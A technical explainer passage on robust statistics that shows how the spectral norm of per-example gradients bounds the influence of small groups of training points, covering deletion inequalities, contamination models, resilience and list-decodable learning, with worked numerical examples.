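# Bounding the influence of training points through the spectral norm of gradients

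## What is a training point's influence, and what is the spectral norm of the gradients?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to fit the formula to a collection of examples. The influence of a training point is the change in the fitted parameters, or in some quantity computed from them, when we remove the point and refit the model. In a large data set, most points have almost no influence, but a few may have a lot, and so may a group of points that each look ordinary. This matters when some of the data could be wrong or could come from someone trying to corrupt the model. The spectral norm of the gradients is a single number, computed from a model and its training data, that bounds the influence of any small group of points.

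### Influence in a least-squares fit

Least squares fits a model by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and observed values. For a line through the origin, y = wx, fitted to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the best slope is Σxy/Σx² = 28/14 = 2, and the line passes through all three points. Adding a fourth point at x = 2 with height y makes the slope (28 + 2y)/18. The slope is still 2 at y = 4, but it is 0 at y = −14 and about −110 at y = −1000, and it keeps falling without limit as y decreases. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) that the breakdown point of least squares is 0.

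In linear regression, a point's influence depends on its input as well as its observed value. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs xᵢ, the leverage of point i is hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the prediction at xᵢ comes from that point's own observed value. Leverage grows as the input moves away from the others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015), dropping point i changes the coefficients by exactly −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the residual, the observed value minus the prediction. So a distant point that lies on the line has little effect. In the lecture's example, the line fitted to a cloud of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding one point with quite typical coordinates, but off the line, lowers the slope to 1.69, while adding a point that is far out on both axes but lies on the line gives a slope of 2.00.

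*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) introduced Cook's distance, which combines a point's residual with its leverage hᵢ. With p coefficients, and tᵢ for the residual divided by its standard error, the formula is Dᵢ = (tᵢ²/p) · hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). It measures how far the whole coefficient vector moves when point i is removed, and it needs no refitting. One of the paper's two examples relates six economic variables to employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 has the largest tᵢ, but the most influential year is 1951, which has neither the largest tᵢ nor the largest leverage.

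### From one point's pull to a matrix

The formulas above rely on the algebra of linear regression, but a version based on gradients carries over to other models. Let fᵢ(w) be the loss on example i, which measures how badly the model with parameters w does on that example. The per-example gradient ∇fᵢ(w) is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each of the d parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the example pulls the parameters in the opposite direction. For least squares, with fᵢ(w) = ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², the gradient is (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is the prediction error times the input.

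We train a model by searching for parameters that minimise the average loss. At such a minimum (unless it lies on the edge of the permitted region), the per-example gradients sum to zero, though the individual gradients are generally nonzero. If we remove a point with nonzero gradient g, the remaining gradients sum to −g. The old parameters therefore no longer minimise the average loss, and retraining moves them until the remaining gradients sum to zero.

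In practice, training stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, so the theory has to allow for this. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the main algorithm in this field, requires only an approximate critical point. When the parameters are unconstrained, this is a point where the gradient of the average loss is nearly zero.

For example, fitting the line y = a + bx to the points (−1, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2) by least squares gives a = 2 and b = 1.

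| Point (x, y) | Prediction | Prediction minus y | Gradient for (a, b) | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) | 1.41 |
| (0, 4) | 2 | −2 | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

The gradients sum to (0, 0), as they should. Stacked as rows, they form the gradient matrix G, which in general has n rows, one for each example, and d columns. G is defined with the mean gradient subtracted from every row, but at an exact fit the mean is already zero, so the subtraction changes nothing.

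The spectral norm of G is the greatest length Gv can have when v is a unit vector. Each entry of Gv is the component of one example's gradient along v. Here GᵀG has 6 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The singular values of G are the square roots of those diagonal entries, √6 ≈ 2.45 and √2 ≈ 1.41, and the spectral norm is the larger one. The v that attains it, called the top singular direction, is (1, 0), which is the direction of the intercept a. Deleting the middle point moves the fit along this direction. The line through the other two points is y = 1 + x, so the intercept drops from 2 to 1 and the slope doesn't change.

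The spectral norm is easy to confuse with two other measures of size. One is the length of the longest row, which is 2 here. The other is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is √8 ≈ 2.83. The spectral norm always lies between the two, which are close together with three points but can be far apart with more. For example, if 100 gradients of length 1 all lie along a single line, fifty pointing each way, the spectral norm is 10. If they instead form fifty opposite pairs, each along its own perpendicular axis, it is only 1.41. The row lengths are the same in both cases, and so is the Frobenius norm, which is 10. The spectral norm is larger when many gradients lie along the same line, and inspecting rows one at a time cannot detect that alignment.

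The matrix GᵀG/n is the covariance matrix of the gradients. Its largest eigenvalue, the squared spectral norm divided by n, is the largest variance of the gradients along any direction. The square root of this variance is the gradient spread, σ. In the example, σ² = 6/3 = 2. Dividing by n makes data sets of different sizes comparable, so duplicating every example multiplies the spectral norm by √2 but does not change σ. The squared Frobenius norm divided by n is the variance summed over all directions, which is 8/3 here. In a model with many parameters, that sum can be very large even when no single direction has much variance.

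In work on neural networks, "spectral norm of the gradient" also commonly refers to the spectral norm of a single layer's gradient. The layer's weights form a matrix, so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is a matrix of the same shape. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, it is a 500 × 1,000 matrix with one row per output, usually averaged over a batch of examples. The gradient matrix G has one row per example, and the same layer would contribute 500,000 entries to each row. The layer's gradient matrix describes how an update acts on that layer, but once averaged, it doesn't show how the examples differ from one another.

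### From a small gradient to a small distance

Gradients measure pull, whereas influence is a distance, and something has to convert one into the other. If the loss surface is nearly flat, a faint pull can carry the parameters a long way. Strong convexity rules this out. A function f is strongly convex with constant κ > 0 if, for all parameter vectors u and w,

f(u) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(u − w) + (κ/2)‖u − w‖².

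In other words, f curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature κ. Let w* be the minimum, where the gradient is zero. Writing the inequality once from w to w* and once from w* to w, and adding the two, gives ∇f(w)·(w − w*) ≥ κ‖w − w*‖². The left side is at most ‖∇f(w)‖ times ‖w − w*‖, and therefore

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖/κ.

In the three-point example, removing the middle point leaves two points whose gradients at the old fit average to (1, 0), a vector of length 1. Their average loss has curvature 1 in every direction, so by the inequality the new fit must lie within distance 1 of the old one, and it lies at exactly that distance. Least squares is strongly convex as long as the inputs vary in every direction. A neural network's loss generally is not strongly convex, so a small gradient does not by itself show that a minimum is close.

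### Who may change the data, and how much

Any claim about bad data requires an assumption about what the bad data may be. Usually the assumption is that up to a fraction ε of the training set, called the contamination fraction, may be arbitrary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines the strong contamination model, in which n clean examples are first drawn from the distribution of interest. An adversary then inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary examples. With 10,000 examples and ε = 1%, the adversary can replace up to 100. The learner receives the altered set without being told which examples were replaced.

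A weaker adversary can only add points. In the version named after the statistician Peter Huber, each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a second distribution, which the adversary chooses without seeing the sample. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) compares the two models and mainly uses the strong one.

For simple estimates, an adversary gains less from deleting points than from adding them. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2023), points out that one added value can move a mean any distance, whereas one deletion moves it far only if the sample already held an extreme value. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their guarantees for the strong model, which allows both, but in their experiments the adversary only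 adds points.

Both models need an assumption about the clean data, because without one it is impossible to distinguish a planted extreme point from a clean one. In the gradient-based work, the assumption is that the gradient spread σ of the clean examples is bounded.

A guarantee against an adversary who chooses the worst possible replacements also covers accidental errors, such as mislabelled samples and faulty measurements. These are common in biological data and can take painstaking manual work to remove. In data poisoning, a real adversary plants training examples to change what a model learns. This may require only a fake user account on a service that trains on its users' data.

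### Older tools and the trouble with many dimensions

Concern about small amounts of bad data goes back to John Tukey's 1960 paper on contaminated distributions. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey was apparently the first to see how sensitive some standard procedures are to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. In the famous example, the standard deviation is a more efficient measure of spread than the mean absolute deviation for exactly normal data, and Tukey asked how many values from a normal distribution three times as wide had to be mixed in to reverse that ranking. Stigler (2010) gives the answer as 0.8% of the data. *Robust Estimation*, an older survey, gives 0.18%, a correction it attributes to Huber, and working out the two large-sample variances confirms the smaller figure. Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation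 of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992), developed a theory of robust estimation, with estimators that lie between the mean and the median. Cook's distance, introduced in 1977, gave regression a practical check on single points.

These tools work well when there is one bad point or few dimensions, but groups of bad points are harder to handle. Removing one outlier from a cluster of similar ones may change almost nothing, because the rest keep the fit nearly the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a related group's total effect can far exceed the sum of its members' separate effects. Checking every group is infeasible, since 1,000 points contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

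Removing points that look unusual fails for a different reason. In a standard normal cloud in d dimensions, a typical point lies about √d from the centre, which is 100 when d = 10,000. An adversary can place 1% of the data at distance 100, all on the same side, and shift the mean by 1, which is one standard deviation in that direction. No test of distance will flag these points. Dropping the examples that the model fits worst is no safer, because coordinated outliers often have lower loss under the fitted model than the real data do, as Diakonikolas and colleagues confirm in their experiments.

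Taking the median of each coordinate does not solve the problem, since its error can also grow like ε√d. Tukey proposed a many-dimensional median that keeps the error near ε for normal data, but computing it is NP-hard in general, and a related method that checks a fine enough grid of directions takes time exponential in d. For decades, the available methods were either slow or fragile. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a way to avoid both problems. Outliers that together shift the mean must lie off to one side of it, which increases the variance along that direction, and a routine eigenvector computation can then find the direction.

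## Why does a small spectral norm limit what a few points can do?

Deleting a few numbers from a list can move the average a long way only if those numbers lie far from the rest, which gives the list a large variance. A small variance therefore limits how far deleting a few numbers can move the average. The same reasoning applies to gradient vectors along each direction, and the spectral norm bounds their variance in every direction.

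### The deletion inequality

The n per-example gradients at the fitted parameters w have mean μ and gradient spread σ. We delete an arbitrary group of εn examples. Their mean gradient is q, and the mean gradient of the remaining examples is p. We want to bound the length of p − μ, the shift in the mean.

The overall mean is a weighted average of the two group means, μ = (1 − ε)p + εq. Subtracting this from p gives

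p − μ = ε(p − q).

So it is enough to limit the gap between p and q. Let v be the unit vector along p − q, and replace each gradient by its component along v, which leaves n ordinary numbers. Their variance is the average variance inside the two groups plus a term for the gap between them:

variance along v = (1 − ε)·(variance of kept) + ε·(variance of deleted) + ε(1 − ε)‖p − q‖².

Diakonikolas and Kane use the matrix form of this identity to show that a small covariance certifies an accurate mean. The left side is at most σ², because σ² is the largest variance along any direction. The first two terms on the right cannot be negative, so the third is also at most σ²:

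‖p − q‖ ≤ σ/√(ε(1 − ε)).

Multiplying by ε gives the deletion inequality:

‖p − μ‖ ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

*Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) proves the inequality in this form and gives a two-point distribution that attains it, so the constant cannot be improved.

Deleting 1% of the examples shifts the mean gradient by at most 0.1005σ, deleting 10% by at most σ/3, and deleting half by at most σ. For a single example, ε = 1/n and the limit is σ/√(n − 1). The limit does not depend on the number of parameters, and it holds for every group of a given size, so there is no need to search through the groups. It shrinks like √ε rather than ε because a smaller group can lie farther from the mean. A group that makes up a fraction ε of the data can be about σ/√ε from the mean before it accounts for all of the variance.

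In the three-point example from the previous section, σ = √2, so the limit for one point is √2/√2 = 1, which equals the shift caused by deleting the middle point.

### From gradients to parameters

At an exact fit without constraints, μ = 0. After the deletion, the average loss on the remaining examples has gradient p at the old parameters, and p is no longer than σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). If that average loss is strongly convex with constant κ, a gradient of length g puts the minimum within g/κ. Writing w′ for the refitted parameters,

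‖w′ − w‖ ≤ (σ/κ)·√(ε/(1 − ε)).

If training stops a little early, when the average gradient still has length γ, the numerator grows by γ. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound of the same form: the distance between the parameters their method finds and the best parameters for the clean distribution is at most a constant times (σ√ε + γ)/κ.

Strong convexity also implies that, on the remaining data, the loss at the old parameters exceeds the loss at the refitted ones by at most ‖p‖²/(2κ), which is at most σ²ε/(2κ(1 − ε)). For small ε, this bound grows like ε, while the bound on the distance between the old and refitted parameters grows like √ε.

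The division by the curvature also appears in a lower bound for a broad class of learners, so it is not just an artefact of this proof. *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods for Statistical Learning with Data-Dependent Oracles* (Scaman, Even and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that get information about the true gradient only through limited or corrupted data. For smooth, strongly convex objectives, even the best such learner has a worst-case excess loss of at least the squared error in estimating the gradient, divided by 2κ. The paper also proves an upper bound of the same form, with a somewhat stricter measure of the error.

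The bound on the parameters can still be loose, because it divides the largest spread by the smallest curvature, which may occur in different directions. Suppose the gradients have spread 10 along a direction with curvature 100, and spread 1 along a perpendicular direction with curvature 1. The ratios of spread to curvature are 0.1 and 1, but the bound uses 10/1 = 10. Rescaling the parameters so that the curvature is the same in every direction removes most of this looseness.

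### An example in which the bound is exact

Suppose we fit y = wx to 100 points with loss ½(wx − y)². Ninety are clean points, with x equal to 1 or −1 and y = x. An adversary planted the other ten, all at x = 1, y = −9. The fitted slope is Σxy/Σx² = (90 − 90)/100 = 0, so the ten planted points cancel the slope of 1 that the other ninety would give on their own.

At w = 0, the gradient (wx − y)x is −1 for each honest point and +9 for each planted one. The gradients sum to zero, and σ² = (90·1 + 10·81)/100 = 9, so σ = 3. Deleting 10% of the points can shift the mean gradient by at most 3·√(0.1/0.9) = 1. Every point has x² = 1, so the curvature is 1 whichever points we delete, and the slope can move by at most 1. Refitting without the ten planted points gives w = 1.

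The bound is exact here because all the honest gradients are equal and so are all the planted ones. Both within-group variances in the derivation are zero, and the gap between the groups accounts for the whole of σ². For groups of other sizes there is some slack:

| Points deleted | Largest possible move of the slope | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
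| 20 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Deleting one planted point changes the slope by 0.09. Ten such changes add up to 0.91, slightly less than the effect of deleting all ten points together, so adding up single-point influences underestimates the group's influence even in this simple case.

Because the bound has to hold for every data set with the same σ, it overestimates the effect for most of them. A later section covers methods that compute a tighter bound for a particular data set.

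### Why a harmful group cannot hide

The inequality also works in reverse. If deleting some group of εn examples would shift the mean gradient by δ, then

σ² ≥ δ²(1 − ε)/ε,

and the largest singular value of the gradient matrix is at least δ√(n(1 − ε)/ε). A small group that moves the mean far must create a large singular value. In the example above, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, which requires σ² to be at least 9, and it is exactly 9.

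Detection relies on this converse. We can compute σ without knowing which examples are bad or how many there are. If σ is small, no small group is shifting the mean gradient by much. When σ is large, the top singular direction is a natural place to look for the cause, and the filtering algorithm described later starts there. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), which states its results in terms of a spectral norm bound on the gradients, explains informally that an adversary's bad data can bias the answer a lot only if they look different from the good data.

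In the previous section's normal cloud, 1% of the points shifted the mean by 1, and no distance test could flag them. The same example shows how much a bound on the spectral norm adds to a check on individual points. Suppose the cloud has 100,000 gradients in 10,000 dimensions, and 1,000 of them are planted, each with length 100 and all pointing in the same direction.

The planted gradients barely change the Frobenius norm, which depends only on the gradients' lengths and their mean. But they raise the variance along the planted direction to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or about 100. Without them, the largest variance along any direction would be about 1.7, almost sixty times smaller. It would be above 1 because, with only ten examples per parameter, by chance some directions look more variable than they are. With the planted examples, σ is about 10, so the deletion inequality limits the effect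 of 1% of the examples to 1.005, very close to the actual shift of 1.

The adversary could try to avoid detection by pointing the 1,000 gradients in random directions, but they would then mostly cancel out and move the mean by only about 0.03. Diakonikolas and Kane note that it may be impossible to tell such outliers from honest points, but also unnecessary, since only outliers that shift the mean in the same direction do much damage. Alternatively, the adversary could give each planted gradient a small component along a common direction and make up the rest of its length in random directions. To keep the variance along the common direction below 1.7, the adversary must limit this component to about 9, which moves the mean by less than 0.1.

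A large σ does not prove that anyone has planted points, because the gradients of clean data can also vary a lot along some direction. If half the gradients are +10 and half are −10, then σ = 10, but deleting 1% of them moves the mean by only about 0.1, a tenth of what the bound allows.

### Comparison with capping each gradient

A more familiar way to limit a point's influence is to limit the length of its gradient. Suppose no gradient is longer than L. At an exact fit the gradients sum to zero, so after we delete m of them, the remaining n − m have a sum of length at most mL and a mean of length at most mL/(n − m). As before, dividing this bound by κ bounds how far the parameters move.

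*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban et al., 2026) uses the one-point version, 2L/(κn). The factor of 2 appears because the objective may include a penalty term, in which case the gradients of the data alone need not sum to zero. The result goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff's work on uniform stability, the property that removing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most a fixed small amount.

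Polat and colleagues point out that ordinary regression has no such L, since the gradient of the squared error grows without limit as the error grows. Clipping imposes one by shortening every gradient longer than L to length L during training. In the 100-point example, clipping at 3 cuts the pull of each planted point from 9 or more to 3. The clipped gradients sum to zero when 90(w − 1) + 10·3 = 0, which gives a slope of 2/3 instead of 0. Clipping at 1 gives 8/9, close to the slope of 1 that fits the other 90 points.

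Clipping therefore works well with one parameter, but with many parameters the cap has to be much higher. Honest gradients with spread σ in each of d directions have length about σ√d, and a cap far below that would shorten nearly all of them. In the example with 10,000 parameters, a cap at 100 does not shorten the planted gradients.

To compare the two bounds, set L = σ√d. The length cap limits the shift to mσ√d/(n − m), and the spectral norm limits it to σ√(m/(n − m)). The cap is tighter when m is below n/(d + 1), or roughly n/d, and the spectral bound is tighter above that. With n = 100,000, d = 10,000 and σ = 1, they cross at ten points:

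| Points deleted | Limit on the shift from the length cap | Limit on the shift from the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 11.1 | 0.33 |

The limit from the cap grows in proportion to m, because the cap allows all m gradients to point the same way at full length. A small spread rules that out for large groups. Bounds built up from single-point guarantees also grow linearly with m. For example, *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) considers models that must forget up to m training examples on request. One way to achieve this is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. To cover m deletions this way, the guarantee for each example has to be m times as strict.

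If a model has more parameters than examples, n/d is below 1 and the spectral bound is tighter for groups of every size. This assumes that the gradients vary about equally in all directions. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, typical lengths are well below σ√d, and the comparison should use the total variance divided by σ² instead of d. When all the gradients lie along one line, the total variance divided by σ² is 1, and the cap can be tighter even for large groups.

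### Resilience

*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) gives a formal definition of resistance to deletion. A set of points is (r, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points has its mean within r of μ. The deletion inequality shows that any set with spread σ is (r, ε)-resilient around its mean with r = σ√(ε/(1 − ε)). Deleting fewer points only lowers the limit, so this r covers every subset in the definition.

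Resilience concerns deleting points, but an adversary usually adds them. Steinhardt and colleagues connect the two through a game. An adversary receives an honest set S of (1 − ε)n points, adds any εn points it likes, and gives the combined set to a second player, who has to estimate the mean of S without knowing which points are in S.

The strategy is to search the mixture for any resilient set S′ of (1 − ε)n points and output its centre. S′ may contain planted points, but S and S′ each leave out only εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n. Keeping only the shared points therefore deletes at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of S. If S is resilient to deletions of that size, the mean of the shared points is within r of the centre of S. By the same argument, it is within r of the centre of S′, so the two centres are at most 2r apart. When the spread is σ, r is σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). With 10% of the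 points planted, the estimate is off by at most 0.71σ, regardless of how far away the planted points are or how many dimensions there are.

For gradients, this means that it is possible in principle to recover the honest mean gradient from contaminated data. Searching through the subsets takes exponential time, but filtering, described in a later section, uses the variance to find a suitable set quickly.

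The strong contamination model also lets the adversary delete honest points, but if their spread was bounded before the deletion, it stays bounded. According to *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019), deleting at most a fraction ε of a distribution raises its variance by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ε). Deleting 10% of the honest points can therefore raise their standard deviation by at most about 5%. Zhu and colleagues use this stability to extend their results from an adversary who only adds points to one who also deletes them.

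Resilience is a weaker condition than bounded spread, so a set can be resilient even when its spread is large. For example, adding one number at 1,000 to 9,999 numbers from a standard normal distribution raises σ from 1 to about 10. The deletion inequality then allows the mean to shift by up to 1.0 when we delete 1% of the numbers. The largest possible shift is only about 0.13, which comes from deleting the outlier and the 99 highest of the other numbers.

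Steinhardt and colleagues prove a similar general result. If a set is (r, ½)-resilient in the Euclidean norm, at least half of its points form a core whose variance around μ is at most 288r² in every direction. The constant is large, but it does not depend on the dimension.

Stronger assumptions about the tails give more resilience. If the kth moments are bounded by σ in every direction, meaning that the average kth power of the distance from the mean is at most σᵏ, then r is of order σε^(1 − 1/k). For ε = 1%, the factor ε^(1 − 1/k) is 0.1 under bounded variance (k = 2) and about 0.03 when k = 4. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) shows that, conversely, if r shrinks at the rate for k as ε goes to zero, then all moments of order below k are bounded.

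### What the bound requires

The κ in the bound is the curvature on the points that remain, because deleting points can also remove curvature. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to 99 points at x = 0.1, y = 0.1 and one at x = 10, y = 0. The distant point keeps the line almost flat, with a slope of 0.0098. Deleting that point raises the slope to 1, a change of 0.99. The bound gives the same figure. The gradient spread is 0.0985, so deleting one point shifts the mean gradient by at most 0.0985/√99 = 0.0099. The curvature on the remaining points is 0.1² = 0.01, which limits the change in slope to 0.0099/0.01 = 0.99. Dividing by the curvature on all 100 points, 1.01, would give a limit of about 0.01, which is far too small.

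The distant point has a leverage of 0.99, and its residual is small because it has pulled the line toward itself. Polat and colleagues found a related effect when they compared two ways of fitting the same data in tests on 44,344 crystal structures. The method that better predicted records after they were deleted and the model was retrained also had the larger change in prediction for more than half of those records. An accurate prediction for a point is therefore not good evidence that the point has little influence.

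One remedy is to add a ridge penalty λ‖w‖² to the objective, which adds curvature of 2λ whichever points we delete. The deletion inequality still applies, because it limits the shift in the mean gradient and holds even when that mean is not zero. However, the penalty also shrinks every fit towards zero.

Sometimes curvature near the solution is enough. Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, study models fitted by matching averages, such as means and variances, to those of the data. They use the gradient's covariance to bound its error, then divide that bound by a measure of how strongly the averages determine the parameters near their true values. This measure plays the role of κ, but the resulting guarantee is only local.

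The bound also depends on the parameters at which we measure the gradients. To bound the effect of a deletion on one fitted model, we only need σ at that model's parameters, but σ can differ at other parameters. In a noise-free regression with standard normal inputs and one slope, the honest gradients are all zero at the true slope, while at a distance t from it their spread is √2·t. An algorithm that deletes points and refits visits several sets of parameters, so Diakonikolas and colleagues assume a bound on the honest spread throughout the permitted region. In one version of their theorem, the assumed bound may grow with distance from the best parameters.

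Finally, σ covers only the points already in the data. In the 100-point example, after we delete the ten planted points and refit, the slope is 1 and all ninety gradients are zero. The spread and the bound are then both zero, which is correct because deleting more of these points changes nothing. But adding one new point at x = 1, y = −89 drops the slope to 0.01. Recomputed at the new fit, σ is about 9.4 and the limit for one point is 0.99, which is exactly how far the slope moved. A cap on gradient length, by contrast, applies to every possible example, including those not yet in the data.

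## What can be learned when most of the data cannot be trusted?

The guarantees in the previous section fail once half of the data is bad. The error limit σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) grows without bound as ε approaches ½, and no better method could avoid this. If half of the points cluster around 0 and the other half form an identical cluster around 100, either cluster could be the good one. Charikar and colleagues showed that a learner can still narrow the answer down to a few possibilities, even when the fraction of good data, α = 1 − ε, is small. Their bounds depend on the spectral norm of the gradients.

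### A short list instead of one answer

In list-decodable learning, the learner outputs a short list of candidate answers and succeeds if at least one of them is accurate. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008. The name comes from coding theory, where the receiver of a badly garbled message may be unable to identify the original but can still list a few possibilities.

Resilience explains why a short list can be enough. Suppose the αn good points have spread σ. By the deletion inequality, any α²n/2 of them have a mean within σ√(2/α) of the good mean. The learner repeatedly searches the data for a set of at least αn points that has this property and shares fewer than α²n/2 points with each set already found, until no more exist. Because the sets are large and overlap so little, there can be at most 2/α of them. When the search ends, the good set must share at least α²n/2 points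 with some set on the list, since otherwise the learner could have added it. By the overlap argument in the previous section, the means of these two sets are at most 2σ√(2/α) apart.

With α = 10%, the list has at most 20 entries, and one of them is within 9σ of the good mean. By comparison, a typical good point in 10,000 dimensions is about 100σ from that mean. The search takes exponential time, however. Charikar and colleagues' main contribution is a polynomial-time method that works for convex losses in general.

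They also introduced the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a few checked examples in addition to the large untrusted set. The learner can use these to pick the right answer from a list. To compare two candidate means, for instance, we can project the checked points onto the line between them and see which candidate is closer. A list of m candidates needs only about log m checked examples, or about log(1/α) for a list of length 1/α, as *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) notes.

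Conversely, a method that needs k checked examples can be used to produce a list of candidate answers when no examples have been checked. The learner repeatedly draws k random points from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they had been checked, and adds the result to the list. With α = 10% and k = 3, about one draw in 1,000 contains only good points, so a few thousand draws will very probably include at least one such draw.

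Crowdsourcing is one application. *A Data Prism* (2017) considers workers who each judge some of n true-or-false statements, when only a fraction α of them are reliable. The number of statements someone must verify depends on α and the desired accuracy, but not on n.

### The quantity S

Let f̄(w) be the expected loss on the distribution that the good examples come from, and let w* be the parameters that minimise it. Charikar and colleagues define

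S = max over w of (1/√(αn)) · ‖[∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f̄(w)] for good i‖,

where the norm is the spectral norm of the matrix with one row for each good example. S differs from the gradient spread σ of the whole data set in three ways. It leaves out the bad points, it measures deviations from the true mean gradient instead of the sample mean, and it takes the largest value over all permitted parameters.

Because S depends only on the good points, nothing the adversary adds can change it. But the learner doesn't know which points are good, so it cannot compute S from the data and has to assume a bound on it.

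S replaces uniform convergence, a standard tool of learning theory. When all the data is good, it is enough to show that the average training gradient is close to the true mean gradient at every permitted w, because minimising the training loss then nearly minimises the true loss. When some of the data is bad, the learner may rely on only some of the good points, and the average gradient over all the good points does little to constrain the average over an arbitrary subset.

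Much the same reasoning as for the deletion inequality also shows that, at every w, the mean gradient of any fraction β of the good points is within S/√β of the true one. For example, the mean gradient of any half of the good points is within 1.42S of the true one.

For mean estimation, the loss is fᵢ(w) = ½‖w − xᵢ‖², with gradient w − xᵢ. The true mean gradient is w − μ, so the difference is μ − xᵢ, which doesn't depend on w. S is the root-mean-square deviation of the good points from μ along the worst direction. With 100,000 good points from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, S is about 1.3, while the average of the points is about 0.32 from μ. As the sample grows, the error of the average goes to zero, but S only falls to 1, so more data cannot bring a bound based on S to zero.

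If the good distribution has bounded variance but heavy tails, a few extreme samples can make S large. Charikar and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many samples as dimensions, then very probably half of the samples can be chosen so that their variance around μ is at most 24σ² in every direction. We can then count that half as the good data and the rest as bad.

### Where the bound is useful

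If the permitted parameters lie within distance r of the origin, the algorithm finds a small ellipse that contains a point w with

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ 18Sr/√α.

We can judge the bound by comparing it with the loss of a blind guess, w = 0. In mean estimation, this guess has an excess loss of ½‖μ‖², which is ½r² if μ lies at the edge of the region. The bound grows only linearly in r, so it is smaller than this loss once r exceeds 36S/√α, or about 114 for S = 1 and α = 10%. The learner can then repeat the procedure on a smaller region around the new estimate.

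For linear classification with the logistic loss, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Charikar and colleagues take standard normal inputs, for which S is constant and r probably is too. The guess w = 0 always has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and no loss is below zero, so its excess loss is at most 0.69. The bound is a constant times 1/√α, and at α = 10%, 1/√α is over 3 even before multiplying by the factor of 18.

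Linear regression has a similar problem. In the noise-free regression from the previous section, the spread of the honest gradients at distance t from the true slope was √2·t, so S is at least √2·r. The bound is then at least 25r², far above the excess loss of the blind guess, which is at most ½r².

### An ellipse around everyone's parameters

In ordinary training, all examples share one parameter vector, so a single bad example can drag it anywhere. Charikar and colleagues instead give each example its own vector wᵢ and keep the vectors together by enclosing them in an ellipse. The algorithm minimises

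Σ cᵢfᵢ(wᵢ) + λ·tr(Y), subject to wᵢwᵢᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

The weights cᵢ start at 1. The matrix Y describes an ellipse centred on the origin, and the constraint requires wᵢ to lie inside it. The trace tr(Y) is the sum of the squared lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. This optimization is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which some unknowns form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time.

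A bad example now affects the good examples' vectors only by changing the shape of the ellipse. The trace penalty is smaller when many examples' vectors point the same way than when they scatter. If 1,000 vectors lie at the same point, at distance r from the origin, they require a trace of r², the same as a single vector there. If they lie at distance r along 1,000 perpendicular axes, they require a trace of 1,000r².

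One example can still stretch the ellipse if its loss is steep enough, such as 10¹⁰⁰ times the squared distance to some remote target. The algorithm therefore checks how well each example could do with parameters that many others support. It finds the vector w̃ᵢ that minimises fᵢ among weighted averages of all the fitted vectors, with no vector receiving a weight above 2/(αn). With 1,000 points and α = 10%, each average must draw on at least 50 vectors. The score

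zᵢ = fᵢ(w̃ᵢ) − fᵢ(wᵢ)

measures how much the example loses by giving up its own vector. A good example has many similar ones, so its score tends to be small. A lone example with a remote target has a huge score.

The algorithm multiplies each cᵢ by 1 − zᵢ/z_max, which removes the highest-scoring point, and solves the program again. It stops when the trace is at most 6r²/α. In 10,000 dimensions with α = 10%, this limit is 60r², compared with 10,000r² for the whole ball of permitted parameters. At most 60 of the ellipse's half-axes can therefore be as long as r.

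A planted cluster of αn/2 or more similar points can keep its weight. This does no harm, because the ellipse can contain several answers.

### Why the ellipse contains a good answer

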